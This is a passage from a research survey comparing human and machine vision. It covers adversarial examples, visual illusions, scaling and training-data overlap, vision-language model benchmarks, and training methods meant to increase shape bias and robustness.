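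Some cues that look like errors to people therefore do predict the label on ordinary photographs. This experiment underlies the defence that networks may legitimately use patterns people miss. It is less clear what those patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small pieces of features people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from any truly useful feature. The patterns also don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite some that exploit no useful feature and that a new network learns nothing from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

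In the two-cue example, the cow classifier stops relying on the background because some training images show a cow on sand. But the useful, invisible patterns that an attacker can reverse may almost never point to the wrong class in ordinary photographs. Adversarial training deliberately creates images where they do. Without such images, longer training does little to stop a network from using these patterns.

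## Whether human vision is a counterexample

People learn to see without being shown adversarial examples, yet they hardly ever mistake one object for another because of a change too small to notice. Human vision is therefore the obvious candidate for a counterexample, either to the universal reading or to the narrower claim that any recogniser must fail in the ways current networks do.

### Assumptions that people cannot switch off

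When people turn a photograph of craters upside down, they usually see mounds, because they interpret the reversed shading as if the light still came from above.

The hollow-mask illusion is stronger. People who look into the back of a face mask usually see an ordinary face that sticks out towards them, even if they know the mask is hollow. If the light comes from above, they see the face as lit from below, because their assumption about faces overrides their assumption about light. The illusion tends to break only at close range, where the two eyes' views differ enough to reveal the true depth.

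People rely on context too. A shape halfway between a B and a 13 looks like a B when it sits between A and C, and like a 13 when it sits between 12 and 14. Context can also make people miss an object. Eckstein and colleagues (2017) reported that people often overlook things that are far too big for their scene, such as a giant toothbrush by a sink, an error that deep networks seldom make.

All of these are heuristics, so human vision is not a counterexample to the universal reading. Human heuristics can also be specific to one class of object rather than apply to surfaces in general. The assumption behind the hollow-mask illusion, for example, is about faces.

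### Illusions as best guesses

On the Bayesian account, an illusion is the most probable interpretation of an image, given assumptions that are usually sound. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 face shapes stick out and one is hollow, and light comes from above in nine scenes out of ten. A hollow face lit from above and an ordinary face lit from below can produce the same image. The odds in favour of the ordinary face are

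(0.999 × 0.1) / (0.001 × 0.9) = 111

so an ideal observer sees an ordinary face, lit from below, with 99% confidence. If the observer then steps closer, and the difference between the two eyes' views is 1,000 times more likely for a hollow mask, the odds fall to 0.111. The observer now sees a hollow mask with 90% confidence. One calculation thus accounts for the misjudged lighting as well as the effect of distance. A collection of separate rules could match it, but would need to specify which rule wins at which distance.

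Critics usually object that a theorist can choose the numbers to suit the result. If people had seen the mask as hollow, the theorist could have assumed that one face shape in five is hollow, and the same formula would have given odds of about two to one for "hollow". Any scene that could have produced the image becomes the best guess if its prior is high enough. Bowers and Davis (2012) called such explanations "Bayesian just-so stories".

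Wichmann and Geirhos raise the related worry that scientists are often tempted to turn a successful tool, such as Bayesian statistics, which began as a way to analyse data, into a theory of whatever they are studying. They also point out that the networks trained without labels to learn about gloss needed no built-in prior or model of how scenes produce images. Since those networks reproduced people's misjudgements, an illusion by itself is weak evidence that the brain calculates with Bayes' rule.

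Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016) argue in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* that a scientist who calls a percept an error must claim to know the true state of the world, and that the label "biased" doesn't explain why the perceiver saw what it did. The first objection is weak for the mask, because anyone can check by touch that it is hollow. It matters more when the supposedly correct answer depends on what the perceiver needs to do.

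The Bayesian account becomes testable when researchers measure an assumption in one task and use it to predict performance in another. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) did something close to this in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*. After practice in which touch contradicted their usual interpretation of shading, people changed the direction from which they assumed light to come, and the change carried over to a different task. A single model of lighting predicts that transfer, but separate rules for each task would not, unless the practice had happened to change them all.

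### Showing people the images that fool networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial examples made for networks affect people. They gave ten convolutional networks an added stage that blurs the edges of an image, as the eye does. They then altered each photograph to fool all ten networks at once, for example into labelling a cat as a dog. They changed each pixel by up to 32 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, which is enough to notice.

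Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two classes. As a control, the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped alterations disturbed the photographs by the same amount but almost never fooled the networks. The researchers also removed pet photographs with large lawns, since nearly all of these showed dogs and participants might have used colour as a shortcut.

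Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the upside-down control. In the most telling test, neither option was correct. For example, people had to choose between cat and dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". More than half the time, they chose the class that the alterations had pushed the networks towards, so the alterations did more than degrade the picture.

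*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for the brief-viewing experiment, apparently using the same participants. The altered pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95% confidence interval). The average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66).

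The team then removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named class.

| The two versions of the photograph | Choices in the networks' direction, above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|
| A cat altered to be more cat-like, and the same cat altered to be less so | 3 to 5 points |
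| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that alteration mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

Cats and trucks are examples of the classes used. The last comparison is the best controlled, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class the question named. But it also required them to answer odd questions, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat.

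When pictures were changed by only 2 steps, people in the last experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Two steps is 0.8% of the brightness range, just inside the 1% limit in Wichmann and Geirhos's conjecture about the bananas and the crocodile. This result doesn't refute the conjecture, because a slight bias towards "cat" in a forced choice is very different from seeing a cat. Even at 16 steps, people made few errors when asked to name the altered objects. But the bias suggests that people are slightly sensitive to some of the useful, fragile patterns that networks rely on.

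Larger changes can affect people much more. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design image changes that strongly disrupted people's answers in a nine-category task or redirected them to a chosen category. The total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, was at most 30. Spread evenly over an image of the usual size with values from 0 to 1, a change of that size would alter each value by about 8% of the range. That is well beyond the limit in the crocodile conjecture, but it undermines the common belief that people are immune to any modest change.

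*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) adds that common attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs fool people too, so some errors counted against networks may be on pictures that people also misread. These photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they contain little other detail that people could use to recognize them.

However, agreement between people and networks is easy to overstate. Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate the labels networks gave to fooling images, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, by Dujmović's team, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the team controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

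There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that people are completely immune. Ford and colleagues, whose argument Veerabadran and colleagues cite, hold that any classifier that sometimes fails on noisy images must have adversarial examples. Suppose random noise with standard deviation σ changes each of an image's 150,528 values, and this makes a recogniser fail 1% of the time. If a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, its distance from the clean image is

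d = 2.33σ

because a normally distributed quantity exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The noise itself has a typical length of √150,528 × σ, or 388σ. A change aimed straight at the boundary could therefore be about 167 times smaller than the noise and still reach it.

This argument might not apply to people if their occasional errors come from lapses of attention, because then no particular image would reliably cause an error. Researchers can't settle this by searching directly for such images because, as Wichmann and Geirhos note, human answers vary from one showing to the next and the brain provides no gradient for an attacker to follow. The experiments do show that many changes that barely affect people reverse a network's answer, so recognition doesn't require weakness to those particular changes.

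### Unfamiliar distortions and a second look

People also cope well with some distortions they have rarely met. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment in which people named 50 to 60% of objects correctly through heavy pixel noise, while three networks scored about 6%, no better than guessing among 16 classes. Training on a distortion made the networks better than people at that distortion, but not at others. Even a network trained on six other alterations, including scattered black and white pixels, gained nothing on a different kind of noise that looks much the same to people. Larger training sets have since narrowed the gap between networks and people on many distortions.

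Movement gives people another source of evidence. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, compared people and macaque monkeys with networks on scenes that kept their motion but had their appearance disrupted. People remained robust, as did the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area important for recognising objects. Most networks trained to recognise things in videos did poorly. Networks trained to predict what happens next did much better, but none reproduced how the monkeys' brain responses shifted over time from mostly reflecting appearance to reflecting motion regardless of appearance.

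More time helps people too. Elsayed and colleagues found that their alterations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look. One altered spider often looked like a snake in a brief flash but not on longer inspection. They suggest that connections running back from later visual areas, or sideways within an area, may correct the first impression. Alternatively, they suggest, people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable to other images, which an attack designed on networks without such connections would not find.

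Looking longer doesn't correct every error. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people misclassified 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls, possibly because the large alterations hid useful parts of the animals. Staring at a hollow mask from across a room also doesn't make it look hollow. A longer look seems to help when it provides more evidence, as stepping closer to the mask does.

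### The illusion that networks did not show

A team at York University in Toronto tested an illusion that changes where an object appears to be. After people watch stripes drift to the right for a while, a stationary object looks slightly too far to the left. The work came out in *Current Biology* in October 2026, according to Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026). The experiments appear in Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position...*

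Twenty-two people watched the stripes for 30 seconds, and later for three seconds at a time. After watching, they saw an object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. Their clicks shifted 0.20 degrees of visual angle to the left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion. On a screen 57 centimetres away, 0.20 degrees is about two millimetres.

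The team fitted a formula that estimated an object's position from activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, then applied it after the monkeys had watched moving stripes. The estimates shifted 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion. After leftward motion they shifted 0.14 degrees to the right, well within chance variation, so the evidence from monkeys is solid only for rightward motion.

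An unmodified network that processes single images can't show the illusion, because identical pixels always produce identical outputs. The team therefore made the units' responses in five such networks weaken during simulated motion, at rates taken from the monkey recordings. The difference between the two directions was still less than 0.002 degrees, compared with 0.33 degrees in people. Two video networks provided a better test because they combine information over time. One, SlowFast, produced a difference of 0.019 degrees, and the other produced almost none.

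The group's earlier conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models* (2024), reported that SlowFast did show a bias similar to the monkeys'. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because SlowFast may have a very faint version of the illusion. The difference of 0.019 degrees is tiny, but it is about five standard errors above zero, given how much it varied across the 40 images.

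Counting this as a failure of recognition would be odd, since the object had not moved and the networks located it correctly. The experiment shows that primate vision has a quirk that current networks lack. An engineer who wants a machine to predict what people will see needs to reproduce it. Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest that such shifts may come from a process that keeps perception stable in a changing world, but they did not test whether that process helps with recognising objects.

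### What makes a comparison fair

Even if a network reproduced an illusion, it might do so by a different mechanism than people do. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the "rotating snakes", a still picture that seems to move. A network reproduced the effect, but people need small eye movements or blinks to experience it, and the network had neither.

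Good performance is just as ambiguous. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones among distracting lines. It scored 99.95%, while people scored 88% on similar images. People seem to follow a contour all the way round, but the network may not have learned to, since its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour. A version of BagNet, which uses only small patches of an image, scored close to 90% on the original task, mainly by finding the loose end of a short line. ResNet-50 apparently used some other method, because it succeeded on images where BagNet failed.

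Funke and colleagues also recommend matching the conditions as closely as possible and stating any differences that remain. In one of their case studies, a reported gap between people and machines in object recognition disappeared when they made the test more equal. Viewing time often differs. Geirhos and his colleagues showed each picture for a fifth of a second and then covered it with noise, to limit feedback from later visual areas. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test with distorted images, gave its 19 participants two and a half seconds. An ordinary image network has no equivalent of viewing time, since it processes each picture only once.

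Experience is harder to match between people and networks. Other researchers had trained networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, found that they learned poorly, and concluded that the task probably needs feedback like the brain's. Funke and colleagues instead started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. With 28,000 examples for each problem, it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the set without any feedback. Funke and colleagues point out that adults also come to such a task after a lifetime of seeing.

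A lifetime of seeing provides a lot of data even by the standards of machine learning. People move their eyes about three times a second, so in twelve waking hours they take in some 130,000 separate views. At that rate, a baby would take nine or ten days to see as many views as ImageNet has images (1.2 million), and about 76 years to match one of the largest training sets (3.6 billion). The baby's views mostly show the same few rooms and people, from angles that change smoothly, and hardly any come with a label. When an adult does better than a network trained on ImageNet, we can't tell from that comparison alone how much of the advantage comes from the design of the brain and how much from what it has seen.

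## How far larger models and larger datasets have reduced the errors

In the ten years after AlexNet, the largest collections of training images grew about three thousandfold, from 1.2 million to 3.6 billion images, and the networks grew with them. Many of the characteristic failures declined over that time, as they should have if the scale view is right. But the larger collections were also more varied, and training methods changed, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from size.

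### Distorted photographs and texture

The best early evidence for the scale view is *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021), which compared 52 networks with 90 people. Standard networks made many more errors than people on distorted photographs, and made them on different pictures. They missed some that every person recognised and recognised some that every person missed. The paper reports that training standard networks on extremely large datasets was enough for them to match or beat people on distortions they had not met in training. To some extent, these networks also began to fail on the same pictures as people. Learning without labels, a more biologically inspired method, helped much less.

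Nobody deliberately added those distortions to the training sets, but hundreds of millions of photographs from the web will include many that are grainy, faded or out of focus. The networks may therefore have seen similar distortions during training.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) also reported a rise in shape bias, to 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. That closes about five-sixths of the gap between people and the best network in the original cue-conflict test. But the visual anagrams showed that a network with a high shape bias may still not recognise whole shapes, and that a network doesn't have to be especially large to recognise them.

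### Whether the training images already contained the test

Whether the test conditions were already familiar from training matters even more for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. A mid-sized version correctly classified 42.3% of sketches of ImageNet's classes. Networks trained only on ImageNet typically get about 14% of those sketches right, even if they are more accurate than that version of CLIP on ordinary photographs.

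Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP did well because its training images included close matches for the test images. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images with which other researchers had reproduced CLIP. About 3.1% of the test sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly identified 35% of the sketches with no close match in its training images and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

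This correlation doesn't prove that the matches caused the success, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a match. The team therefore removed the matches and trained CLIP again from scratch. They measured the similarity of two images by how closely a CLIP network's internal descriptions of them agreed, and dropped an image x from LAION if, for any test image t,

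similarity(x, t) > the highest similarity between t and any ImageNet training image

After this, the training set contained no images closer to the test images than the closest ones in ImageNet. The starting collection held about 201 million images, including ImageNet's.

| Test images | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 50.2% | 44.8% | 8.3 million |
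| Paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 72.9% | 69.5% | 5.7 million |
| Photographs chosen because ResNet-50 found them hard (ImageNet-A) | 23.3% | 23.0% | 0.14 million |
| Objects in unusual positions and views (ObjectNet) | 44.0% | 43.7% | 0.27 million |

Removing the close matches from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on sketches by about five points. It still scored some 30 points above the 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it had not simply memorised the test.

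But Mayilvahanan and colleagues had removed only the images that most closely matched the test images. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats. They said they were not measuring how CLIP would do on a style it had never seen, because that would require a reliable way to find every sketch in the collection.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by several of the same researchers, later attempted this. It sorted LAION's images by style and trained some CLIP networks on natural photographs alone. These networks did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the paper concluded that web-scale training had given only an illusion of generalising to new styles.

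The two results are compatible if CLIP needs some sketches to learn what sketches are like, but doesn't need a sketch of every kind of object. It could then recognize a sketched dog by combining what it learned about sketches with what it learned about dogs from photographs. That would be better generalization than Yuille and Liu's argument about the number of combinations suggests. But it would also mean the gain on sketches came largely from widening the training set until sketches were no longer out-of-distribution.

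Which images a model was trained on mattered more than how many. OpenAI's collection and LAION-400M are about the same size, but the same network design scored 31.4% on ImageNet-A when trained on OpenAI's images and 21.6% when trained on LAION's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues halved LAION by removing duplicates and very similar images, and accuracy on sketches fell by less than a point. They also found a quarter of LAION that was roughly as good for training as the whole, though they chose it for its similarity to the test sets. These results support the training view, which credits the variety of the images, at least as much as they support the scale view.

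### More accurate, but less like a primate

If scale made networks see more as people do, the most accurate networks should also be the best models of primate vision. For several years, networks that recognised objects better also better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report from three datasets that this relation has since reversed.

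Brain-Score is a public ranking of networks as models of the brain. Its organisers fit a weighted sum of a network's units to recordings of neurons in monkeys looking at pictures, then test the fit on held-back recordings. Among the best networks at each level of accuracy, the predictions improved with accuracy up to about 70% on ImageNet, where they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, the predictions became worse.

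For the second dataset, experimenters had recorded from neurons in monkeys that looked at different points in the same natural scene, to map how strongly each neuron responded to each part of the picture. Linsley and colleagues compared these maps with several hundred networks from a public library. About 30% of the networks (111) matched human accuracy on ImageNet, and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

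The third dataset comes from ClickMe, an online game in which people taught a network to recognise objects by highlighting the parts of each picture they thought identified the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these highlights with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 agreed best with people, capturing about half of the variation in their highlights. Agreement dropped steeply in more accurate networks.

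Linsley and colleagues attribute the mismatch between networks and neurons to networks having kept gaining accuracy by using features that people don't use, such as watermarks, background textures and statistics of the whole image. Among the less accurate networks, those trained on more data predicted the neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, the number of weights, the variety of the training data and the type of architecture made no detectable difference. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to base their decisions on the regions people had highlighted, the networks predicted the neurons better, which makes it more likely that the choice of features causes the mismatch.

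The decline may also come from optimizing for a single benchmark, ImageNet. Every network in the second and third comparisons finished its training on ImageNet's labels. Above a certain accuracy, the only way to score higher on those labels may be to learn the habits of the people who assigned them and the backgrounds in the photographs. A large network that skipped this final training might not show the decline. In the ClickMe result, part of the lead of the network at the peak may come from the method of measurement, because adversarial training makes the map of influential pixels smoother and easier to read.

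The reversal need not contradict the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that errors became more human-like as training sets grew. They recorded which distorted pictures a network got wrong, while Linsley and colleagues measured which parts of an undistorted picture it relied on. A network and a person could both fail on a very blurred picture of a cat even if one relies on the cat's ears and the other on the sofa. A poor match with monkey neurons does not mean poor recognition either, since the networks that matched worst were among the most accurate. The result is evidence against the idea that scale alone will lead to human methods, but it reveals little about how many errors scale can remove.

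### Answering once and answering every time

The largest systems today are vision-language models, and people ask them to do much more than name an object. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models for Google DeepMind on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

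The usual score is the share of questions a model gets right on one try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, in which a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

If a model had the same chance p of being right on every answer, and each answer were independent of the others, it would pass a family with probability

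p^16

which is only 61% for p = 0.97. The actual average of 85.8% is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives the figures for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on the strict measure. That is equivalent to about 48 wrong answers out of 2,176, in only ten or so of the 136 families, or nearly five wrong answers in each. The five best models could also solve every family at least some of the time. They had the necessary ability for these questions but used it unreliably.

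The other models were less consistent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest of the 18 passed 18.6%. These differences can't be attributed to scale alone, because the models also differ in training data and methods.

The figures do not measure how often models err in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. The comparison with people is also more favourable to the models than the test's name suggests. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models' scores. Comparing people with models on the strict measure would require asking people 16 times too, and their lapses of attention would also add up.

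Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts included an image, so a wrong answer was about twice as likely on a prompt with an image as on one without. Mistakes about position, direction or the course of a path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting for another 23%. More reasoning time helped the models far less on visual questions than on those involving text and symbols.

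### Tests made of what models still miss

Models score much lower on two other recent tests. BabyVision, from January 2026, has 388 tasks based on visual skills that people develop very early, such as following a line through a tangle or spotting the one pattern that differs from the rest. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that, at launch, adults scored 94.1% and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was next among the proprietary models, with 34.4%. On a smaller version that 80 children also took, most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old.

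BabyVision attributes the models' low scores to a "verbalization bottleneck": the models turn a picture into language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. The small benefit of extra reasoning in Humanity's First Exam fits this explanation. But the image reaches the language model as lists of numbers, not as a sentence. The detail could equally be lost earlier, in the network that processes the image, and the low scores don't show where the loss occurs.

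*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent test. It has 2,876 questions, each of which three people working independently had to answer correctly. Su and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the image, and then those that models had already mastered. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier relative of GPT-6.2 Astra, came first among eight models with 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. The lowest score was 24.0%.

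A question counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in three tries, which raised these scores. A model with only a 30% chance on each independent try would score 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But Su and colleagues had also removed the questions that models answer easily, which lowered the scores. Humanity's First Exam uses strict scoring, but the best models can now answer most of its questions. The 92.4% and the 65.6% therefore don't contradict each other, and neither measures how often a model misreads an ordinary picture.

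The open model Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking scored 22.2% on BabyVision, a test of early vision, and 32.4% on HumanSightBench, a test of everyday vision on which it had three tries. These scores suggest that the two tests may be roughly similar in difficulty. If they are, the rise in the top score from 49.7% on BabyVision in January to 65.6% on HumanSightBench in November probably reflects some progress, though part of it comes from the extra tries.

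### Where the errors are now

The best networks are now at least as accurate as people on the distorted photographs of the 2021 comparison. The largest networks now follow texture over shape much less often, and networks whose training included sketches fail on sketches much less often. For vision-language models, HumanSightBench allows a more detailed comparison, here between the newer GPT-6 Astra and the older Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking, which was also tested on BabyVision.

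| Ability | Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising patterns in grids | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| Recognising shapes | 38.1% | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 32.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising contours | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Reading the content of a text | 27.7% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 8.4% | 27.5% |

The comparison is rough because the older model received resized images and the two models come from different companies, but the improvement is very uneven across tasks. Most models had scored zero on BabyVision's line-tracing task, and now two of the eight models in HumanSightBench solve at least 80% of such questions. Counting has improved much less. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed every try on 61.8% of the counting questions.

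One of those questions asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, but four leading models gave totals between 16 and 171, which changed from one try to the next. A person would have to go through the rings one by one and keep track. This error is more like a procedure carried out badly than a shortcut, and models that can crop or zoom while they reason may do better.

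Other errors persist in a different form. A network that labels a desk "desktop computer" because of the screen and mouse relies on which objects usually appear together, and vision-language models rely on similar expectations about words. In one HumanSightBench picture, a jagged speech bubble contains the letters "cirto". Four leading models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. The assumption that text in a speech bubble is correctly spelled is nearly always right, but it fails when someone needs to know the exact letters.

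None of these tests includes adversarial examples, and more ordinary photographs are unlikely to help much with those.

Even models that do well on the shape questions can still fail to recognise a whole shape. Su and colleagues describe a picture of a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, which the people who checked the question could identify. The same four models called it a cat, a tiger or a fox, apparently because of the shape of its ears and the colour of the stripes. Su and colleagues chose this case as an illustration and don't say how common such errors are, but the error closely resembles what convolutional networks did with scrambled silhouettes in 2018.

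## What changes to training remove, and what they leave

Engineers can change a network's training data, loss function and the procedure that adjusts its weights without designing a new kind of network. This has removed a large share of some characteristic failures, but many of these changes work only against a shortcut that someone has already identified.

### Repainted photographs

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) reported the preference for texture and introduced its best-known remedy, training on a dataset called Stylized-ImageNet. To make the dataset, a program repaints every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and keeps the original label. The large outlines remain, but brushwork replaces fur, scales and bark, so texture no longer indicates the class.

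Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, compare four ways of training a ResNet-50.

| Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | On corrupted photographs | On drawings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% | 23.8% |
| Repainted | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% | 26.9% |
| Both together | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% | 27.6% |
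| Both together, then ordinary | 20.5% | 76.8% | 42.3% | 25.6% |

Training on repainted pictures alone raised the shape bias by 60 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly 16 points. Training on a mix of the two collections lowered ordinary accuracy by only 1.4 points and gave the best results on corrupted photographs and on renditions.

The 2018 paper attributed these gains in robustness to the stronger shape bias, but these figures make that doubtful. The network with by far the highest shape bias did slightly worse on corrupted photographs than the ordinary one. The network in the last row has no more shape bias than the ordinary one, yet it did better on all three test sets. Training on more varied images probably helped more than shape bias did. The visual anagrams are another reason for doubt, since training on restyled images barely changed the configural shape score.

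### Line drawings first

Line drawings remove texture more completely. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) used a program to turn the photographs in STL-10, a small ten-class dataset, into line drawings. They trained a ResNet-18 on the drawings and then on the original colour photographs.

A network trained only on the photographs correctly classified 68.8% of new photographs and 16.7% of line drawings. Training on drawings first raised these figures to 73.6% and 29.5%. Starting instead with pictures in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso helped less, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. After starting with drawings, the network also classified cue-conflict images by shape more often. With a different network on ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 68.8%.

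The network learned almost nothing from the drawings that it could apply directly to photographs. After training on drawings alone, it classified 10.7% of photographs correctly, and guessing would give 10%. The drawings do seem to have provided a better starting point for the colour training that followed. During that training, the network lost much of its skill with outlines. A network trained only on drawings got 62.6% of outlines right, more than twice the figure after colour training.

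### An infant's view

Newborn babies see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a similar start would help a network. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and degraded the training images to match each age. In their balanced version, one pass through the training images represented two months, so the full 25 years took 150 passes.

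For sharpness, the program blurs an image of width w with a spread of

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x)

where x is visual acuity as a fraction. At 20/600, a viewer has to stand 20 feet away to see what a normal adult sees from 600. An image 224 pixels wide then gets a blur of about 9 pixels, which shrinks to 0.3 pixels at normal adult acuity. For colour, the program mixes a grey copy of the image with the original, in proportions that depend on the colour sensitivity S at that age:

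image = (1 − S) × grey + S × colour

For contrast, it splits the image into waves, from broad to fine, and deletes every wave weaker than a threshold

T = P β (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the strength of the strongest wave, t is age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity, which rises to 1 in adulthood. The constants β and λ set how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls.

On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. With the version of the diet tuned for accuracy, shape bias was 70% and accuracy was 65.0%. The balanced version produced a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the version tuned for shape produced a shape bias of 90%, close to the human figure.

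Contrast accounted for most of the effect. On its own, it gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three changes together. Lu and colleagues explain that strong waves carry the overall form of an object, while weak ones carry mostly uniform texture. Shape bias ended up lower when the team showed the same kinds of degraded image in random order.

The diet also helped with a harder test, in which an abstract shape is hidden in the layout of a natural scene. People find these shapes effortlessly. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7% of them, and one trained on restyled images identified 14.3%. The figure was 16.4% with the accuracy-tuned diet and 36.2% with the shape-tuned diet, so most of the gain required the version that gives up ordinary accuracy.

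Lu and colleagues then tried 16 distortions, including noise, snow and JPEG compression. At high severity, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on most of them, and three to four times as accurate when the image quality was poor. The training included blur, so better results on blurred pictures are unsurprising, but it did not include noise or snow. Accuracy under a strong attack that uses the network's gradient rose from 11% to 39%, so the network still misread most of the attacked images.

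*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports similar gains in robustness to distortions for networks that learned without labels from videos of objects. The videos became more colourful and sharper over the course of training, and they included the smooth changes of view that infants experience.

Park and colleagues found that degraded early images didn't help if texture still predicted the class. These results don't contradict that finding, because the contrast filter deletes much of the texture. Park and colleagues also found that a strong shortcut in later training quickly erases the benefit of a good start, which is more worrying, though the benefit lasted better in a simpler task with textured digits. In that task, a small network with attention was tested on images whose texture conflicted with the digit. If the texture had matched the digit in only a quarter of its early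 images, it still classified 95.4% of the test images correctly after one further pass of training, compared with 48.0% if the texture had always matched.

### Giving the exceptions more weight

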